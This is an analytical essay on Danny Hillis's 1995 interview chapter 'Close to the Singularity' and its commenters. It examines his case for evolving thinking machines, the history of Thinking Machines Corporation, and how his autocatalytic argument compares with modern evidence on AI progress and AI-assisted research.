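# Danny Hillis's "Close to the Singularity" (1995) and the comments on it in The Third Culture

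## What was The Third Culture, and who was Danny Hillis when he spoke in it?

"Close to the Singularity" is the last chapter of John Brockman's *The Third Culture* (1995), a book of interviews with 23 scientists. The speaker is W. Daniel "Danny" Hillis, an American computer designer. Hillis thinks people will create a thinking machine by evolving it inside a computer, because engineering one would take far too long, and he expects something beyond human beings to arrive within his listeners' lifetimes. Six other contributors comment on him at the end: the computer scientists Marvin Minsky, Christopher Langton and Roger Schank, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the biologist Francisco Varela and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. The singularity in the title is the point when technology, above all machine intelligence, changes the world so much that people before it cannot foresee what follows.

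Brockman sorts the chapters of *The Third Culture* into five parts. The first four cover evolution (seven chapters), the mind (seven), the origins of the universe (four) and complex systems (four). Hillis's chapter is the only one in the fifth part, which takes its title, "Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves", from a phrase of his. In a short preface to that part, Brockman says that Hillis draws together many of the book's ideas, including Minsky's and Langton's.

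### The book and how Brockman made it

The phrase "third culture" comes from the British writer C. P. Snow. In *The Two Cultures* (1959), Snow complained that literary people had taken to calling themselves "the intellectuals", excluding scientists. In a second edition four years later, he hoped for a third culture in which the two groups would talk to each other. Brockman kept the phrase but changed its meaning. In the book's introduction, *The Emerging Third Culture*, which his website Edge reprints, he says that literary intellectuals still do not talk to scientists, so scientists have begun writing books directly for the public. Those scientists are his third culture, and he makes the polemical claim that they are "taking the place of the traditional intellectual". *Immodest Ambitions* (1995), a review in Christianity Today, finds in the interviews a common ambition to lead modern culture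 and suggests that such an ambition invites hard questions.

Brockman quotes several contributors on the subject, and Hillis was less combative than most. Hillis said that many scientists write popular books because the scientific community gives them no way to publish certain kinds of ideas. He also said that people could no longer imagine the lives their children would lead. His own chapter fits the first remark, since a forecast that something incomprehensible will happen within a few decades would have been hard to publish in a computer science journal.

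Over three years, Brockman talked one-on-one with the contributors about their own work and each other's. He turned thousands of pages of transcripts into continuous first-person narratives and cut out his questions. The speakers read their own transcripts, and some edited them, but Brockman warns in the introduction that the chapters do not represent their writing. So the claims in "Close to the Singularity" are things Hillis said aloud and let stand, which commits him to them less firmly than a paper would. A jump between two paragraphs may also mark where Brockman cut a question.

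The chapter opens with another contributor's remark about Hillis, followed by a biographical note, his narrative, and further comments. *A Dynamical Pattern* (Langton, 1996) opens the same way, with a remark by Hillis about Langton. Brockman states that the contributors' remarks about other scientists are general and "were not made as responses to the text", although their placement after the narrative makes them look like replies. He does not say whether any of the six commenters had seen a draft of what Hillis said, and no known account of the book settles the question. The six were talking about Hillis and his work at Brockman's prompting, so their silence on the singularity is not evidence that they accepted or rejected the idea.

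Brockman reused lines by Minsky, Dennett and Gell-Mann from *The Third Culture* for the chapter on Hillis in *Digerati* (1996), a later book of interviews in which Hillis talks mostly about the Internet. The lines fitted the new subject as well as the old one. Tromer, in *Eran Tromer's Book Reviews*, judged that the interviews were the real substance of *The Third Culture* and that much of the surrounding material was filler. Edge posted Hillis's chapter without the closing comments.

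Brockman also had a business interest in some of his contributors, as their literary agent. The introduction acknowledges this but doesn't name them. Two profiles name nine of the 23 as clients. *Nimble Deal-Maker For Stars Of Science* (1997), on Edge, lists Steven Pinker, Lee Smolin, Dennett, Alan Guth, Nicholas Humphrey, Niles Eldredge and Gell-Mann, and Brown (2007), in *The Hustler*, adds Richard Dawkins and Martin Rees. Both profiles came out after the book, so they are weak evidence of who was a client in 1995. Guth is a clear case, because Brockman talked him into writing a book after a newspaper interview in January 1991. Of the six who comment on Hillis, Dennett and Gell-Mann were clients at some point. Neither profile mentions Hillis.

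Friendship probably influenced the tone more than money did. Brockman recalls in *Digerati* that he first talked to Hillis by telephone one Sunday morning in 1988, and that Hillis rang his doorbell in New York three hours later to continue the conversation. When Brockman returned the visit, he sat with Hillis and the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould as they discussed what parallel computers meant for evolutionary theory, while Minsky played Mozart in the next room. People in such a circle are likely to speak warmly of each other, which is a reason to discount their praise somewhat.

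### Serial computers and the Connection Machine

Hillis was a graduate student at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Minsky was his mentor, when he had the idea that made his name. In college, he and some friends had built a computer that could play tic-tac-toe out of 10,000 Tinkertoy parts. He ultimately wanted to build a mind, and he believed that ordinary computers had the wrong structure for it.

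The ordinary computer was serial, meaning that it carried out one instruction at a time. (The book also calls it a von Neumann machine, after the mathematician John von Neumann.) In *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves*, the web posting of the chapter and its preface (Hillis and Brockman, 1996), Hillis complains that a serial computer gets slower as it stores more facts, because it has to search through them one by one. A person seems to look at everything at once and pull out the relevant piece. The brain does this with components much slower than a computer's, so Hillis concluded that it must gain its speed by doing many simple things simultaneously.

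For example, to turn a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 dots into its negative, a serial computer flips the dots one at a time, which takes 65,536 steps. A massively parallel computer, in which thousands of simple processors work at the same time, can give each dot its own processor and flip them all in one step.

Counting the white dots is harder because the processors have to combine their results. They can add the results in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of sums, so 65,536 results take 16 rounds. *Final Report*, a study of Hillis's company for an MIT course, gives the general rule that such operations on *n* items take time proportional to the logarithm of *n*, while a serial machine takes time proportional to *n*. Extra processors don't help with tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before.

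The picture has 65,536 dots because the first Connection Machine, the CM-1, had up to 65,536 processors. Each was tiny, handling a single bit at a time with about 4,000 bits of memory. At each step, all the processors either carried out the same instruction or did nothing. The name refers to the wiring between them. Hillis pointed out that a sliced brain is almost all connections, and found that the hardest part of the design was the "telephone system" that let the processors communicate. The Computer History Museum's *CM-1* gives a price of $2.5 million for the full machine and describes it as useful only for certain problems.

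### Thinking Machines Corporation

Hillis reckoned that the machine would take hundreds of people and tens of millions of dollars, which was too much for a university. The science journalist Gary Taubes told the story of what followed in a magazine article, *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995). In May 1983 Hillis, Minsky and Sheryl Handler, who had taken part in starting a genetic-engineering firm, founded Thinking Machines Corporation. William Paley, the founder of the broadcaster CBS, and other investors put in $16 million. (The museum dates the company to 1982, but Hillis himself gives 1983.)

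Its most important backer was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Defense Department, which wanted computers that would let weapons recognise targets and understand spoken orders. DARPA gave the company a $4.5 million contract in 1984 and later subsidised most of the CM-1's sales, of which Taubes counted only seven. The machine suited hardly anyone except artificial intelligence researchers, few of whom could afford it. It could not run FORTRAN, the language most scientists programmed in, and it had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which scientific simulations depend on.

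The machine also didn't do especially well at the work Hillis had designed it for. According to *Final Report*, a Cornell professor who tried to search text with it reported "horrible" results, because whole documents would not fit in the processors' small memories. Some of the company's own engineers thought it was a toy for many of its intended uses.

The next model, the CM-2, ran FORTRAN and could take 2,048 floating-point units. Hillis said he had intended the CM-1 for artificial intelligence researchers, but the main buyers of the CM-2 were "scientific users and oil companies". The sales brochures switched from promoting language processing to promoting drug design and the study of how waves pass through rock. American Express bought two Connection Machines. In 1989 the company made its first profit, $700,000 on revenues of $45 million. Yet David Waltz, who ran its artificial intelligence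 group, told Taubes that many early customers did most of their computing on the floating-point units and ignored the tens of thousands of small processors that had been the point of the design.

In August 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DARPA had subsidised the sale of about 24 Connection Machines. The subsidies came to $55 million, a fifth of all the revenue Thinking Machines had ever had. The government was embarrassed and ended them. That October the company announced a new model, the CM-5. Hillis claimed that, with enough processors added, it would have the highest theoretical peak performance of any supercomputer, but at the time it was slower than the CM-2. The company lost $17 million in 1992. In August 1994 it filed for protection under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a firm keep operating while it reorganises, and Hillis left soon afterwards. In November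 1995 the company announced a plan to return as a software company (Thinking Machines, 1995). By 1996 Hillis was a vice president of research and development at Disney.

Hillis covers all this in a couple of sentences in the chapter. He says the company spent ten years becoming the maker of the world's biggest and fastest computers, and "we were so distracted with all this scientific computing" that he made much less progress on the thinking computer he had started out to build. This explanation is candid but incomplete. Taubes and *Final Report* both describe a company that turned to science because artificial intelligence could not pay its bills, so the scientific work also kept it in business.

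Hillis also might not have built his thinking computer even if customers had made no demands on him. He later conceded that he had been "personally naive about how difficult common sense reasoning was", and the company found that the old problems of artificial intelligence needed new algorithms and software as well as new hardware. In the chapter, he similarly admits that he had believed people could engineer each piece of intelligence separately. He had come to think this would take three hundred years, so he turned to simulated evolution, which breeds programs from random beginnings.

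Nobody in the chapter mentions the bankruptcy. The biographical note calls Hillis the company's chief scientist, and Langton, in his comment, hopes that Hillis can "extricate himself from the business chores" of the firm and get back to science. This suggests that Langton was speaking before the company filed for Chapter 11 in August 1994, but it doesn't prove it, because Hillis stayed for a while after the filing and could still have had business chores then.

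Hillis's interview probably dates from 1993 or later, since he speaks of founding the company in 1983 and of "the next ten years". Brockman talked to the two men separately, so the date of one conversation doesn't establish the date of the other. The company was bankrupt by the time the book was published, but both conversations seem most likely to have taken place before the filing. If so, Hillis was still chief scientist of a working computer manufacturer when he said the singularity was close.

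## What did Hillis argue, and does each step hold?

Hillis starts from a difficulty he had met as an engineer. He says people design something as complicated as a Connection Machine by dividing it into boxes, agreeing on how the boxes will connect, and sending a team off to build each one. A thinking machine made this way would need a vision box, a grammar box and a story box, which he assigns to Tomaso Poggio, Steven Pinker and Roger Schank. Poggio would then split vision into depth perception and colour recognition, the depth team would split its own box again, and tens of thousands of people would end up making modules. Hillis believes this could work in principle, because the brain does nothing that a universal computer couldn't do, but he thinks it would take three hundred years in practice.

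He doesn't explain how he reached that figure, and he uses it mainly to mean "not in my lifetime". His reason is that the brain is probably not neatly partitioned. Living things are hierarchical at a coarse level, but their parts also interact in ways that cut across the hierarchy, and fixed interfaces would rule those interactions out. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers could copy the brain module by module, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could build some other kind of mind, since a thinking machine need not be organised like a brain. His own example also slightly weakens his argument. He says that even the Connection Machine's designers don't really understand how its few hundred billion active parts interact, yet they were able to build a working machine from modules.

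### Breeding a program that sorts

Humans evolved, so Hillis proposes to run evolution inside a computer. His example is a program that puts words into alphabetical order. The computer makes a hundred million random sequences of instructions, runs them all, and scores how well each one sorts. None of them can alphabetize, but one may happen to put two words in the right order. The computer keeps the best tenth and deletes the rest. It then makes new programs by exchanging subroutines between pairs of survivors, adds some mutations, and scores again. Hillis says he ends up with a perfect sorter, more efficient than anything he could have written by hand, although he specified only the result he wanted.

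He also says that a generation takes a few milliseconds, so a few minutes of computing equal millions of years of evolution. At 3 milliseconds a generation, five minutes (300,000 milliseconds) gives 100,000 generations. That is 2.5 million years for a species with a generation time of 25 years, as humans roughly have, but only 100,000 years for one that breeds every year.

The figure of a hundred million programs is harder to accept. Running that many in 3 milliseconds means running 33 billion a second. Each of the 65,536 processors in the first Connection Machine would have had to run and score about 1,500 programs per generation, in two microseconds each. The machine's entire memory was about 260 million bits, which leaves fewer than three bits to store each program.

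Hillis's own earlier published figures were more modest. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reports 100 to 1,000 generations a minute on that machine, or 60 to 600 milliseconds each, with populations of up to about a million. Even if the largest population had run at the highest speed, the figures in the chapter would need a machine two thousand times faster. Later models were faster, but hardly by that much. Perhaps he meant the hundred million only as a first batch, from which a much smaller population then evolved. His remark that complicated cases take "a few hours" fits the published speeds better, since 100,000 generations would take between 100 minutes and 17 hours.

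The 1990 experiment is also the best evidence on whether the method works. In it, Hillis evolved sorting networks rather than general programs. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, such as "compare items 3 and 7, and swap them if they are in the wrong order." Hillis calls these comparisons exchanges, and the aim is to sort 16 items with as few of them as possible. R. C. Bose and R. J. Nelson needed 65 exchanges in 1962 and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others got down to 63 in 1964 and to 62 in 1969, and later in 1969 a researcher named Green found a network with 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

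Hillis put 65,536 networks on a two-dimensional grid and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. The computer scored each network on a sample of test lists and kept the better half, and the survivors mated with their neighbours on the grid. The best resulting network used 65 exchanges, no better than the human result of 1962. Hillis found two reasons the search did no better. A population got stuck once it reached a fairly good network, because it could not improve without first getting worse. Also, after the first few generations almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so the scores no longer separated good networks from bad.

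To fix this, Hillis evolved the tests as well. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exploited it multiplied, and the networks had to change. These runs did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network used 61 exchanges.

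This result is impressive, but it supports the chapter less than it seems to. The evolved network beat everything people had designed before Green's and lost to Green's by one exchange. It could not have beaten Green's, because Hillis had set 60 exchanges as the minimum length. He says in the chapter that his programs evolved "from nothing", but he started all of these networks with the 32 exchanges that open most of the best human designs, which is about half of a 60-exchange solution. Sorting is also unusually easy to score. A network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort anything, so 65,536 tests are enough to show whether a 16-item network works. Nobody has a comparable test for thinking. In the paper, Hillis wrote that the kinds of problem on which simulated evolution does well "are not well understood".

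### Programs that nobody wrote

The most capable AI models today come from a different procedure, gradient descent. Engineers begin with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, initially set to random values. They measure how badly the network predicts the next piece of a text, calculate which small change to each number would reduce the error, make all the changes at once, and repeat. There is no population and no mating, and the computer calculates the direction of each change, which Hillis's method would have to find by trial and error.

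The two methods are nevertheless similar. Hillis's 1990 paper lists gradient descent among the search procedures whose goal is "very similar" to that of simulated evolution. In both, people decide what to reward, and the computer finds a program that earns the reward but that nobody wrote and nobody fully understands. Predicting text also provided an automatic score for something close to general ability, which sorting could not. It also fits Hillis's passing remark that a machine would have to be part of human culture to be smart, although he imagined the machine interacting with people, not reading what they had written. He was right that engineers would not assemble a capable machine from separate parts for vision and grammar, and that they would search for one using a score, but judging by results so far, he picked the wrong search method.

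Simulated evolution has since returned, combined with language models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps a pool of programs, scores them automatically and breeds new ones from the best. A language model makes the mutations by proposing edits based on earlier programs and their scores, so the changes are informed guesses. The search therefore needs far fewer candidates. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, while Hillis's sorting runs tried up to 330 million networks, though the problems differ too much for a strict comparison. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time.

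A diagram in the AlphaEvolve paper divides the work as Hillis did, with a human defining "What?" and the system figuring out "How?" *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator, which the user normally provides, the "fitness function". But specifying what one wants is a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that would steer it to valid solutions. Hillis's example doesn't show this work because everyone already knows what alphabetical order is.

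### The pilot and the airplane

Hillis cannot explain how his evolved sorter works, but he can test it. "It's an obscure, weird program, but it does the job," he says. He asks whether anyone should let such a program fly an airplane, and answers that passengers already do, because a human pilot's brain is a program produced by a very similar method. He says people have great confidence in that program. He has much less confidence in the airplane, even though many very smart engineers designed it precisely. He recalls flying in a 747 with Minsky, who read out a card boasting that the plane had hundreds of thousands of tiny parts, all working together, and asked Hillis whether that didn't make him feel confident.

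The analogy shows that people can reasonably trust something without knowing how it works inside, but it leaves out most of the reasons for trusting pilots. Pilots learn to land airplanes from instructors, not through natural selection for that skill. Examiners test them, and airlines have watched a great many of them fly for decades. Passengers, being human, also know roughly how pilots fail, such as by getting tired or misreading an instrument. A newly evolved program has no such record, and it may fail in ways that no person would. If an airline installs the same program in every cockpit, it will fail in the same way in all of them.

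So everything depends on testing, and Hillis's experiment shows how testing can mislead, since nearly all his networks were soon passing tests that gave him little information. He could use a complete check for sorting, but no finite list of cases covers every flight. The parasites were probably his best answer to this problem, because they search for the cases in which a program fails, but he does not mention them in the chapter.

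Google's engineers faced a milder version of the choice when they wanted a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres. According to Novikov and colleagues, they chose AlphaEvolve's solution over one from deep reinforcement learning, which would have been a neural network trained by trial and error. AlphaEvolve's rule performed better, and it was a few lines of code that a person could read and debug, which they considered essential for such an important system. So evolved programs can be readable, and people responsible for expensive machinery prefer them that way.

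### A process that feeds on itself

Hillis next considers how quickly the machine will come. He says that people are using evolved programs to make faster computers, which will run the evolution faster, so the process is autocatalytic, meaning that its products speed it up. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge had made similar arguments before him. Hillis names no evolved program that had improved a computer. He also does not say how strong the feedback is, which matters a great deal.

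Let *x* be the power of computers and *t* be time. Suppose that better computers help in simple proportion, so that doubling *x* doubles the rate at which *x* grows:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*₀e^(*kt*)

Here *k* is a constant and *x*₀ is the starting value. This is exponential growth. It is autocatalytic in exactly Hillis's sense, and it gets very large, but *x* is finite at every date and always takes the same time to double. No moment is special. Now suppose that the feedback is stronger, so that doubling *x* makes it grow four times as fast:

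d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*)

The denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kx*₀), when *x* becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. *x* also becomes infinite in a finite time if its growth rate is proportional to any other power of *x* above 1, though the date can be far off if the power is only slightly above 1. With a power below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

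Nothing real becomes infinite, so the second equation must fail before the date when it reaches infinity. A singularity in Hillis's sense, a change that people cannot foresee, does not strictly need infinity; fast exponential growth might be enough. But "it's autocatalytic" does not by itself establish that any particular moment is close. Engineers used computers to design chips for decades while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, which looks like the first equation. The stronger claim requires doubling times to shrink.

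AlphaEvolve is a clear example of the loop Hillis described, and its early effects were small. Its scheduling rule recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve runs on the Gemini family of language models, and it sped up one of the core routines for training them by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future Google chip, although other design tools later found the same improvement independently.

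More recent evidence points to a stronger effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurement for METR with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling times changed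 by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves were much less certain.

Doubling times have shrunk, as the stronger feedback requires, but far less than the squared equation would predict. By 2025 they had fallen by only about a third over many doublings. They could also have shrunk for reasons unrelated to feedback, such as companies spending more money.

METR tried to separate the causes at one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for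 about 80 percent of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, may be less than a year away. He grants that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise kept the same pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

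There is also evidence on the other side. The acceleration reported in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's.

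Hillis's loop is therefore real, and it has probably become strong enough to matter. Whether it stays that strong depends on the parts of research that are hard to score, and difficulty of scoring was also the weak point of his alphabetizing example.

### A billion years, then a hundred million

Hillis uses the history of life to argue that change is accelerating. Particles organised themselves into chemistry, chemistry into life, and single cells into multicellular organisms, which formed societies bound by language. He sees thinking machines as the next step. In Hillis and Brockman, he says that the first step lasted a billion years, the second a hundred million, and later ones even less, and that things now change within decades.

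His first figure is reasonable. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and the oldest widely accepted traces of life are about 3.5 billion years old, so life took at most about a billion years to appear, and perhaps only a few hundred million if the older, disputed traces are genuine. His second figure is badly wrong. The oldest widely accepted multicellular organisms with complex cells are algae that lived between 1 and 1.6 billion years ago, and animals are younger. That step took around two billion years or more, longer than the step before it. Simple chains of bacteria are older, but they hardly fit Hillis's description of multicellular life as incomprehensible to a single cell.

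His numbers also give an absurd date if taken literally. If every step takes a tenth as long as the last, the series adds up to about 1.1 billion years no matter how many steps it has. If it started when the Earth formed, it would have finished about 3.4 billion years ago. He surely meant the numbers to illustrate acceleration, not to serve as a formula.

Later steps do come faster. Animals appeared roughly 600 million years ago, language probably within the last few hundred thousand years, writing about 5,000 years ago and electronic computers in the 1940s. But people choose such lists in hindsight, and they remember recent events in more detail than old ones. A list that included the first cells with nuclei and left out writing would look less smooth. Stephen Jay Gould, another contributor to the book, denied that evolution progresses towards anything. Even a real pattern among five or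 six dissimilar events would be weak evidence for a forecast of the next few decades, and the measured doubling times of AI are much better evidence.

### Something incomprehensible

Hillis concludes from this that something incomprehensible will happen early in the next century. "Maybe it's the creation of intelligent machines," he says, or maybe telecommunications will merge people into a global organism. He compares his generation to amoebas when single-celled life was becoming multicellular, which couldn't work out what they were creating. He also observes that people talked about the year 2000 when he was a child and were still talking about it at the end of the century, so the future had been shrinking by one year per year.

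That last observation is clever, but it is evidence of how people imagined the future, not of what would happen. The year 2000 was also a round number, and people talked about other dates once it had passed. The forecast is loose because it covers two very different outcomes and because "incomprehensible" is too vague to test. The timing is more specific, since Hillis expects the change within the next few decades and within his listeners' lifetimes.

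He later leaned towards the second outcome. In *Emergences*, a talk to other scientists, Hillis (2019) said that the next level of organisation was probably already forming out of people and technology together, and gave corporations and nation states as examples. He argued that they have their own goals, which need not match those of their founders, customers or shareholders. No individual can control them, because a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls, a principle known as Ashby's law. He did not rule out humanlike AI, but he did not expect it to emerge first.

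The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the East India Company had grown very large without computers. Hillis replied that it had not held together as tightly as a modern corporation. Brooks then pointed out that the company had its own information technology, since its clerks were taught standard handwriting and arithmetic, which made them interchangeable. If Brooks is right, this kind of superhuman organisation is about four centuries old, and the people inside it understood it well enough to run it, criticise it and write its history.

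## What did the other contributors reply?

None of the six commenters mentions the singularity or machines surpassing people. Five praise Hillis, and Roger Schank doubts that Hillis's computers are much use. Only Daniel Dennett and Schank discuss whether much faster computing changes what people can build, which Hillis's plan depends on, and they disagree. The contributors say plenty about thinking machines elsewhere, in their own chapters and in their comments on other people, especially the physicist Roger Penrose.

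### A thin thread through a huge space

Dennett gives Hillis the strongest support. He starts with the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose imaginary machine defines the space of all possible computations. An ordinary serial computer can in principle carry out any of them, but people can't wait a billion years for results, so Dennett says that any one design can explore only a "vanishingly thin thread" of the space. Reaching other parts requires other designs, and he calls massively parallel ones everybody's first, second and third choices. He credits Hillis with one of the first practical examples, which he says set off a gold rush.

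A serial computer can still compute anything a parallel one can, but it may take much longer. A single processor can do the work of *p* processors of the same kind by doing each one's share in turn, so a job that takes them *T* steps takes it roughly *p* × *T* steps. A job that takes the 65,536 processors of the first Connection Machine a day would take one of them about 180 years. Dennett's unexplored regions therefore contain programs that people could always have written but would not have lived to see finish. The machine's real speed advantage over serial computers was much smaller than 65,536 times, because their processors were far more powerful than Hillis's tiny ones.

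In his chapter, *Intuition Pumps* (Brockman, 1996), Dennett explains why he expects something good to come from such machines. He says that systems in which many half-independent parts compete look wasteful, but that competition is a great way to get something well built. He calls neural networks "ultimately evolutionary" because the strengths of their connections change over time. This idea of evolution is looser than Hillis's, and it has held up better because it fits how today's models learn.

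Langton makes a similar case for parallel machines, also in his own chapter. He thinks the brain's wiring is crucial, whereas early researchers in artificial intelligence reasoned that they could ignore it because all universal computers are equivalent. A serial computer can reproduce what comes naturally to a parallel system only by simulating that system, which is slow.

### Praise for the man

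Minsky's comment is warm and mostly about Hillis's talent. He says Hillis found ways to run many algorithms in parallel that people had thought were strictly serial, and expects him to become one of "our major evolutionary theorists". He also admires Hillis's mechanical gift for noticing, as he walks through a room of stuff, that several odd pieces would fit together. Minsky had mentored Hillis and cofounded his company, so he was hardly neutral. Brockman later put the opening of this comment above *Special Relativity* (Hillis, 1999), an essay on why nothing can go faster than light.

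Langton praises Hillis's ability to enter an unfamiliar field and quickly reach its open problems. Gell-Mann says he is very fond of Hillis and considers him a deep thinker. He also says, "I wish I knew and understood more about his work," so his praise is weak evidence about the work itself.

Minsky's own chapter contains a disagreement with Hillis, his former student, that his comment leaves out. Hillis hopes to use "some general principles of organization" to make something that goes beyond people. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, says that the brain works on hundreds or perhaps thousands of principles, and calls the mind a collection of kludges, or improvised fixes. Evolution kept adding parts to make up for the faults of older ones, and could not redesign what the body already depended on. If Minsky is right, there may be no neat theory of intelligence to find. Hillis's method could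 still work, because it doesn't require anyone to understand what it produces, such as his evolved sorting program, which was also a kludge.

### Varela's doubt about evolution

Varela calls Hillis's evolved software "pretty impressive" and describes the programs as little bugs that compete until selection produces an optimal code. But he is not sure it has much to do with biological evolution. He doesn't explain why, but Langton's chapter suggests a good reason. A farmer who mates the woolliest sheep decides what counts as success, while in nature nobody decides, and an organism's chances depend on the other organisms around it. Langton says most evolution in computers had been of the farmer's kind.

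Hillis's alphabetizing example is also of that kind. But Langton names him among the people who had learned to let programs set problems for one another, and the "parasites" in Hillis's 1990 sorting experiment did so. Varela's doubt therefore applies more strongly to the example in the chapter than to Hillis's best work, though Hillis chose the task there too.

Varela disagrees with Hillis more deeply about the brain. Hillis says the brain is an information-processing device that does nothing a universal computer could not do. In *The Emergent Self*, Varela (2001) denies that the nervous system processes information at all, because an information-processing system needs clear inputs and the nervous system runs in loops that have none. He concludes that the brain can't be understood as a computer "in any interesting sense".

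If Varela were right, Hillis would lose his reason for thinking that a computer could do what a brain does, but the argument is not convincing. A computer can simulate a system full of loops, and Varela himself had devised models of living cells in which simple units respond to their neighbours, which computers simulate easily. He may be right that "computer" is a poor description of the brain, but it does not follow that a computer could not imitate one.

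### Schank on speed

Schank, who worked on programs that understand stories, is the only openly sceptical commenter. He grants that Hillis had a neat idea and made a breakthrough in getting massively parallel machines to work. But he says the machines have had no impact on his own research and that it is "not at all clear why you'd want one". He argues that they only make things faster, and "the issue isn't speed; it never has been." He thinks the real problem is figuring out what to do with a computer.

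This was a fair judgement of the Connection Machine, because many buyers ignored its small processors. Even Minsky came close to agreeing when he said in his chapter that computers were already powerful enough to simulate minds, if someone could describe the minds clearly enough for programmers.

Schank sets out his alternative in his own chapter of Brockman's book, where he attacks what he calls the "magic-bullet theory", the belief that somebody will invent a trick in a garage, put it into a computer, and make the computer intelligent. He argues that people become intelligent by working hard at learning for years, and that a machine would likewise have to accumulate a tremendous amount of knowledge, with each new piece "lovingly handled" in relation to those already there. To learn for itself, a machine would have to read the *New York Times* every day, ask questions and have conversations.

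Schank doesn't mention Hillis here, but simulated evolution looks like a candidate for the magic bullet, since the programmer supplies only a goal and a score. Both men also feared that they would not live to see very intelligent machines. Schank had turned much of his attention to education, while Hillis looked for a faster method. They agreed more about knowledge, since Hillis also thought that a machine would have to take part in human culture to become smart.

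### What the language models needed

Language models make it possible to test Schank's view. Their training cost follows a simple approximate rule:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

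In June 1993 the fastest supercomputer on the Top500 list was one of Hillis's own, a CM-5 at Los Alamos that managed about 60 billion operations a second. Even with enough memory, it would have needed roughly 170,000 years to train GPT-3, which is small by 2026 standards. The method that eventually worked therefore needed much faster computers. Somebody may yet find a program that thinks well on a 1995 computer, as Minsky's remark implies, but nobody has.

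Schank was right that a machine would need to read a lot, and if anything he underestimated how much. Three hundred billion tokens are about 225 billion words. If an issue of the *New York Times* contains 100,000 words, a machine reading one issue a day would take more than 6,000 years to read that much. But Schank should not have treated speed and knowledge as alternatives. The formula shows that every extra token requires more computation, so a slow computer cannot read enough.

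The amount of training text also matters separately from the amount of computing. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) compared two DeepMind models that used about the same amount of computing to train. Gopher had 280 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla, though smaller, scored 67.6 percent on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 60 percent for Gopher.

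But Schank was wrong about how the knowledge would get in. A network picks up facts about restaurants or the French Revolution as it is trained to predict text, without anyone entering them one by one. This is fairly close to the magic bullet he ridiculed, except that it works only with an enormous amount of text. Companies then train the models on conversations and human judgements of their answers, which is closer to the schooling he had in mind.

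Better algorithms account for much of the rest. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They found that growth in computing had contributed more than better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) traced most of the efficiency gain they could explain to the replacement of older networks called LSTMs with transformers. Transformers can process all the tokens of a training passage at once instead of one after another, and their advantage grows with the amount of computing.

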